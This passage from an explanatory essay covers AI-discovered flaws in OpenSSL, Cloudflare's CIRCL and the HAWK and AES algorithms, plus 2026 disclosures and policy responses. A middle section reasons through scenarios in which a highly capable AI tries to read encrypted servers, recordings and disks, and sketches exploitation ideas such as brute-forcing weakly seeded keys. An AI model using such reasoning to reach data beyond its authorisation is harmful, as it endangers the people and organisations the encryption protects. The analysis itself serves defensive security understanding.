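CVE-2025-69418, by contrast, was a failure of encryption itself, but OpenSSL rated it Low. It affected OCB, a way of using AES that encrypts a message and detects tampering. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a 40-byte message contains two full blocks and 8 leftover bytes. OpenSSL's fast routine encrypted the full blocks but did not advance its position in the message, so the code for the leftover bytes started again from the beginning. The last 8 bytes stayed readable, and an attacker could change them without detection. OpenSSL's standard interface avoids the problem by handling full blocks and leftovers separately, and TLS does not use OCB. The flaw affected only programs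 that called the low-level routine directly with a message whose length was not a multiple of 16 bytes.

AISLE claims to have found five of the seven April flaws, but OpenSSL (2026) lists it as the first to report only three of them. AISLE reported the other two after several others already had. One of those two had six separate reports between 13 February and 30 March, and AISLE's was the last. An employee of Red Hat, a software company, reported the only April flaw that OpenSSL rated above Low. AISLE argues that the April results show its combination of several models outperforming a single powerful one, since Anthropic had reported only one of the seven flaws. These counts are weak evidence for that, because they don't account for how hard each company looked.

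The June release included several logic bugs in the cryptographic code. OpenSSL (2026) credits Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, alone or with others, with finding seven of the 18 flaws it lists, but does not state what tools he used. One OCB function ignored the initialisation vector supplied by the calling program, so every message encrypted under the same key used the same starting value, which could reveal the messages' contents. In another mode of AES, the code did not compute the value that proves a message is authentic when the message was empty, so an attacker could forge empty messages without knowing the key.

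A third bug could reveal a private key in Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on a secret over an open connection. Each party should check that the number it receives belongs to a safe set. OpenSSL used the other party's parameter for this check when it should have used its own. A malicious party could therefore recover the victim's long-term private key after a few exchanges, without solving the hard problem that protects Diffie–Hellman. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because few systems use this type of key in a way that exposes them to this attack.

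The only June flaw rated High was a memory-safety bug that could crash a program checking a signed message, or perhaps let an attacker run code. Thai Duong of the security firm Calif found it with Claude and Anthropic's researchers. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* reports that AI may also have found many of the other June flaws.

Several of these flaws were found more than once before a fix was available. Four people separately reported a flaw, fixed in June, that could let attackers forge encrypted messages or, in some applications, do much of what they could do with the message key. The first report reached OpenSSL on 12 March, almost three months before the fix. An attacker with similar skills or tools could have found the flaw in that time, although there is no evidence that one did.

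Other libraries do not necessarily share these flaws. None of the September or April flaws affected BoringSSL, according to BoringSSL's 2025 notice and its *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026). Google had removed some of the faulty code when it created BoringSSL, and OpenSSL's developers introduced other flaws after the projects split.

### Wrong key shares in Cloudflare's CIRCL

*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven bugs that AI tools found in CIRCL, an experimental library of newer cryptographic methods from the internet company Cloudflare. Chaliasos and Pham work with zkSecurity, which is building and selling an AI auditing tool called zkao. zkao found one of the bugs, and general-purpose models found the other six using instructions written by the firm's experts.

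One bug was in CIRCL's implementation of threshold RSA, which splits a private key into shares so that a chosen number of people must cooperate to sign. The program hides the key in a polynomial, f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and gives person number x the value f(x) as their share. This requires exact powers of x, but CIRCL computed them in floating point with 53 binary digits of precision, which cannot store every whole number above 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15). For example, 3^34 is 16,677,181,699,666,569, but it rounds to a number ending in 568. CIRCL would multiply that error by a very large secret coefficient, making the share wrong.

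Chaliasos and Pham use 20^16 as an example, which is about 6.6 × 10^20 and far above 2^53. The share comes out wrong in this case because CIRCL converts the floating-point result to a 64-bit integer, which can hold at most about 9.2 × 10^18. Rounding is not the cause, since floating point can store 20^16 exactly. The number equals 5^16 × 2^32, and the format stores powers of two separately.

People with the wrong shares may be unable to produce a valid signature together. The AI rated the bug critical for this reason, but Cloudflare rated it low because the problem was unlikely to arise in practice. The ratings also differed for four of the other bugs.

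| Bug in CIRCL | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact powers in threshold RSA | Critical | Low |
| Forged proof, because the prover could choose the security level | High | Low |
| No check that messages differ when verifying combined signatures | Medium | High |
| Proof check confused positive and negative numbers | High | Low |
| Faulty check on a pre-shared key | Medium | Medium |
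| Integer overflow when combining threshold RSA shares | High | Medium |
| Broken access control in attribute-based encryption | Critical | Critical |

The AI rated four bugs too high and one too low by Cloudflare's standard. Underrating a bug is probably more dangerous, since a busy maintainer might put off fixing it. The AI and Cloudflare agreed about the worst bug, a one-line mistake in how the code for attribute-based encryption handled "and" conditions. This kind of encryption is meant to let only people with a certain combination of attributes read a message, and the bug broke that restriction.

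The seven bugs came from a much larger set of AI candidate findings. zkSecurity's staff confirmed each one, checked whether an attacker could exploit it, and reported it to Cloudflare. Chaliasos and Pham write that "AI candidate findings are cheap while trustworthy reports are not". Cloudflare has fixed all seven, though it had already heard about the pre-shared key bug from someone else.

### Why the severity ratings disagree

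People disagree about severity too. OpenSSL rated the January CMS bug High, one step below its top rating, while US government agencies initially scored it 9.8 out of 10. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12028-1* later listed it at 8.8. AISLE scores an April flaw 9.1, while OpenSSL rated it Low. That flaw could make a program read up to 15 bytes too many, which would crash it only if the extra bytes were in memory the program was not allowed to use. It would not reveal the bytes to an attacker.

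Much of the disagreement comes from how each rating accounts for the software around the library. OpenSSL's maintainers lowered their ratings when they knew that TLS did not use the faulty function or that few applications called it. A model that reads only the library's code can infer what a bug would do but has less evidence of how many programs it would affect. The average risk matters to a maintainer deciding what to fix first, but a flaw rated Low can still expose the few systems that use the faulty function to an attacker who targets them.

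## Do implementation bugs mean that cryptography cannot stop a very capable AI?

According to this argument, the strength of an algorithm does not limit what an AI can reach. This is most convincing for systems in use, but encrypted data can also exist where no running program has the key. The three thought experiments below test the argument, assuming that the AI is excellent at finding bugs but cannot break the algorithms.

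### A server, a recording and a disk

Suppose a company's web server runs a cryptographic library with an unpatched flaw. The server has to keep its keys in memory and decrypt what customers send, and the AI can send it as many messages as it likes. If the flaw leaks memory, as Heartbleed did, the AI may obtain the keys. If the flaw lets the AI run code on the server, it can read the decrypted data without the keys. Neither attack requires breaking the cryptographic algorithm.

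Now suppose that the AI has only a recording of last year's encrypted traffic, and that both parties have erased the keys that encrypted it, as usually happens in modern TLS. To set up a connection, each side picks a temporary secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both get the same key. They delete the secrets and the key when the connection ends. The server's long-term private key only signs the exchange to prove the server's identity, so an AI that steals it later still cannot decrypt the recording.

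A bug that the AI finds in the server today usually won't help either. The AI could use it to break in and look for saved copies of the messages, but that would again be an attack on a live system. A bug helps the AI read the recording itself only if it affected the traffic at the time and left a trace in the recorded bytes. A skipped signature check leaves no such trace, because it only helps an attacker who interferes while the connection is open. A few bugs do leave one, such as OpenSSL's OCB bug, which left up to 15 bytes at the end of some messages unencrypted. Anyone with a recording could still read those bytes.

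The third case is a disk encrypted with AES under a random 256-bit key, and every copy of the key has been destroyed. The AI can study the disk and knows every bug in the program that encrypted it, but this does not help because even that program could not decrypt the disk without the key. A stolen laptop is an easier target because its key may depend on a password the AI can guess, or be stored in a chip whose protections the AI can bypass.

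Weak key generation is an exception in both the second and third cases. Suppose a bug made the disk program's random number generator start from one of only 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion. The key would still be 256 bits long and look random, but there would be only that many possible keys. An AI that knew about the bug could run the generator from every starting value and try each key. At a million keys per second, this would take at most 72 minutes. The same method works on recorded traffic if a bug made the temporary secrets predictable. A patch would protect only new data, because the attacker already has the old ciphertext.

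Bugs therefore mostly expose data that somebody can still decrypt. This includes most of what an attacker would want, since people usually encrypt data they intend to use again. But an AI that is very good at finding bugs could still fail to read an encrypted recording or disk if the keys were strong and no copy of them survives.

### Can defenders fix the bugs first?

The server in the first case is vulnerable only until its owner installs a fix, and AI can help to write fixes as well as attacks. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, which helped attackers at first but later became a standard tool for defenders. Developers can also run a model on new code before release, when attackers have not yet seen it. Carlini and colleagues still expect a turbulent transition, during which attackers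 could have the advantage.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about this transition. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also argued that defenders can already use AI to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories sell AI or cloud services, so they have a commercial interest in the advice.

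The case for defenders depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries, and so far they have not. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported remain unpatched. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that people are struggling to sort, check and fix all the bugs language models find.

A flaw remains dangerous after its patch is released, because attackers can study the change to work out what was wrong. Mythos Preview turned one patched Linux flaw into a working attack in less than a day. If an owner installs updates a month late, an attacker with a similar model has plenty of time to do the same.

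Some devices, including small connected ones that use wolfSSL, may never receive the fix. The NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, warns that the algorithms a device uses to check its firmware may be difficult or impossible to update. AI could therefore make a well-run company's servers safer than they are today while leaving old routers and industrial equipment open to attack.

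### What a proof can rule out

Unlike a search for bugs, formal verification gives defenders a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, including inputs that no tester would think to try. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that works on formal verification, published proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash. These proofs are much stronger evidence than years of fuzzing without a crash.

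The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and to inputs smaller than 64 MB. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, which run different machine instructions, and the proofs do not automatically apply to those instructions.

The more important limit for cryptography is that a proof covers only the property it sets out to prove. A proof that a program never crashes would not rule out a mistake in checking certificates. Botan's faulty code accepted forged certificates without crashing, so it could have been correctly proved never to crash, and so could the code with the "goto fail" bug. Even the code with the Heartbleed bug might have passed if the proof covered only crashes, because servers could leak their memory and keep running.

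To rule out the Botan mistake, someone would have to prove a different property, such as "the program accepts a certificate only if a trusted issuer's key signed it". The full rule must also cover expiry dates, permitted uses and chains of several issuers. If its writer forgets one of these, the proof can be correct and the program still unsafe. AI may be able to do much of the proving, but in Anthropic's study of logic bugs, Mythos 5 did far better at this when the researchers supplied the rules.

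Verified code can also fail in ways its proof does not cover. Researchers have reported defects in verified cryptographic code from Cryspen, a company that specialises in it. A program usually combines verified routines with ordinary code that prepares their inputs, handles errors or adapts them to a particular processor, and a mistake there can invalidate the guarantee. A buyer therefore needs to know which parts of a library the proofs cover and what they establish, and cannot learn either from the label "formally verified".

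### The July 2026 attacks on HAWK and AES

AI has also begun to weaken the assumption that the mathematics is the safe part of the system. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found on cryptographic algorithms themselves.

The more serious attack was on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. Post-quantum methods are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if anyone builds a large enough one. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but did not know whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000.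 The human researcher working with it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 private key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is the smallest version and exists as a test for codebreakers. The attack on it takes a few hours on a single server. The larger versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack, although they are much weaker than their designers had believed. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from the standards process, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

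No deployed system used HAWK, and people had broken candidate algorithms before AI could help. Anthropic cites SIKE, an earlier candidate that an attack broke in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK case is new because an AI found a serious weakness that two years of expert review had missed.

The second attack was on a reduced version of AES. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved an existing attack on 7 rounds. At one stage, the older attack had to try 256 values and look each up in a large table. The model found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the new attack is still 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the measure.

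The attack is far from practical, even on 7 rounds. The attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. The result took much longer to check than to find. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it, whereas anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the key.

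Matthew Green's assessment, written that July, more than four months before the December announcements, fits this contrast. He thought HAWK was the much more meaningful result, and noted that Mythos Preview had found the attack by applying known tools more thoroughly than people had. He trusts symmetric ciphers more than public-key algorithms because designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers hard to untangle, whereas a public-key algorithm needs a neat structure that the holder of a secret can reverse. So he saw much more room for AI to make progress against public-key algorithms.

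### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December

Two sets of findings came out within a week of each other and are easy to confuse. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures. Unreleased Claude models helped produce it. The attack needs a quantum computer and exploits the special structure that makes the lattices in these standards efficient to use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains an advantage only when a number called the degree is extremely large. The standards use degrees of 1,024 or less.

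Against the real standards, the new method is far slower than known attacks, which are themselves too slow to matter. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated the method would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. The group thought it was reasonable to expect improvements but did not predict whether they would ever make the attack practical. Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long term.

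The other findings remain secret. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing a program's code would not remove them. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

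OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms, published their methods, or disclosed exactly when they made the discoveries. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that it is also unclear whether the findings only weaken the algorithms or break them completely. Outside cryptographers therefore cannot check the companies' reassurance. Three days earlier, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) had made a similar but narrower assessment, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a threat to a few valuable targets.

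The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that the weak algorithms are public-key ones, because those are what ML-KEM and ML-DSA replace. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's advice still allows a larger curve and RSA for some purposes, but its earlier guidance specified the same choices, so they may be unrelated to a new attack.

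*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers do not use "broken" in the everyday sense. They can call an algorithm broken if an attack takes less work than the algorithm was designed to require, even when that is still too much to carry out. Hurst's objection does not apply to Schneier's report, but an anonymous source is weak evidence, and no official statement has confirmed the break.

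Most recently, the US government asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their AI research into cryptography, and all three have done so, according to Axios and Reuters reports cited in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. The pause does not stop anyone outside these companies from looking for the same weaknesses.

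### What weaker mathematics would change

A practical attack on public-key cryptography would change the second test case most. The recording contains the values the two parties exchanged to agree on their key. If the AI could recover the temporary secrets from those values, it could compute the key, even though both parties had erased it. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Moving to new algorithms would not protect traffic they have already recorded.

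The disk would stay unreadable, because AES does not depend on public-key mathematics. A strong symmetric key is therefore a safer way to keep data from a very capable AI than a key agreed over the internet. The practical difficulty is sharing the symmetric key safely.

Replacing the algorithms can also introduce new bugs in the code. The wolfSSL certificate flaw, for example, affected only copies of the library with ML-DSA or EdDSA switched on. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. The programs that implement them are newer still. Ryan, writing before the NSA's warning, thought that people already using the lattice standards were in more danger from mistakes made while hurriedly changing keys or algorithms than from the lattice attack.
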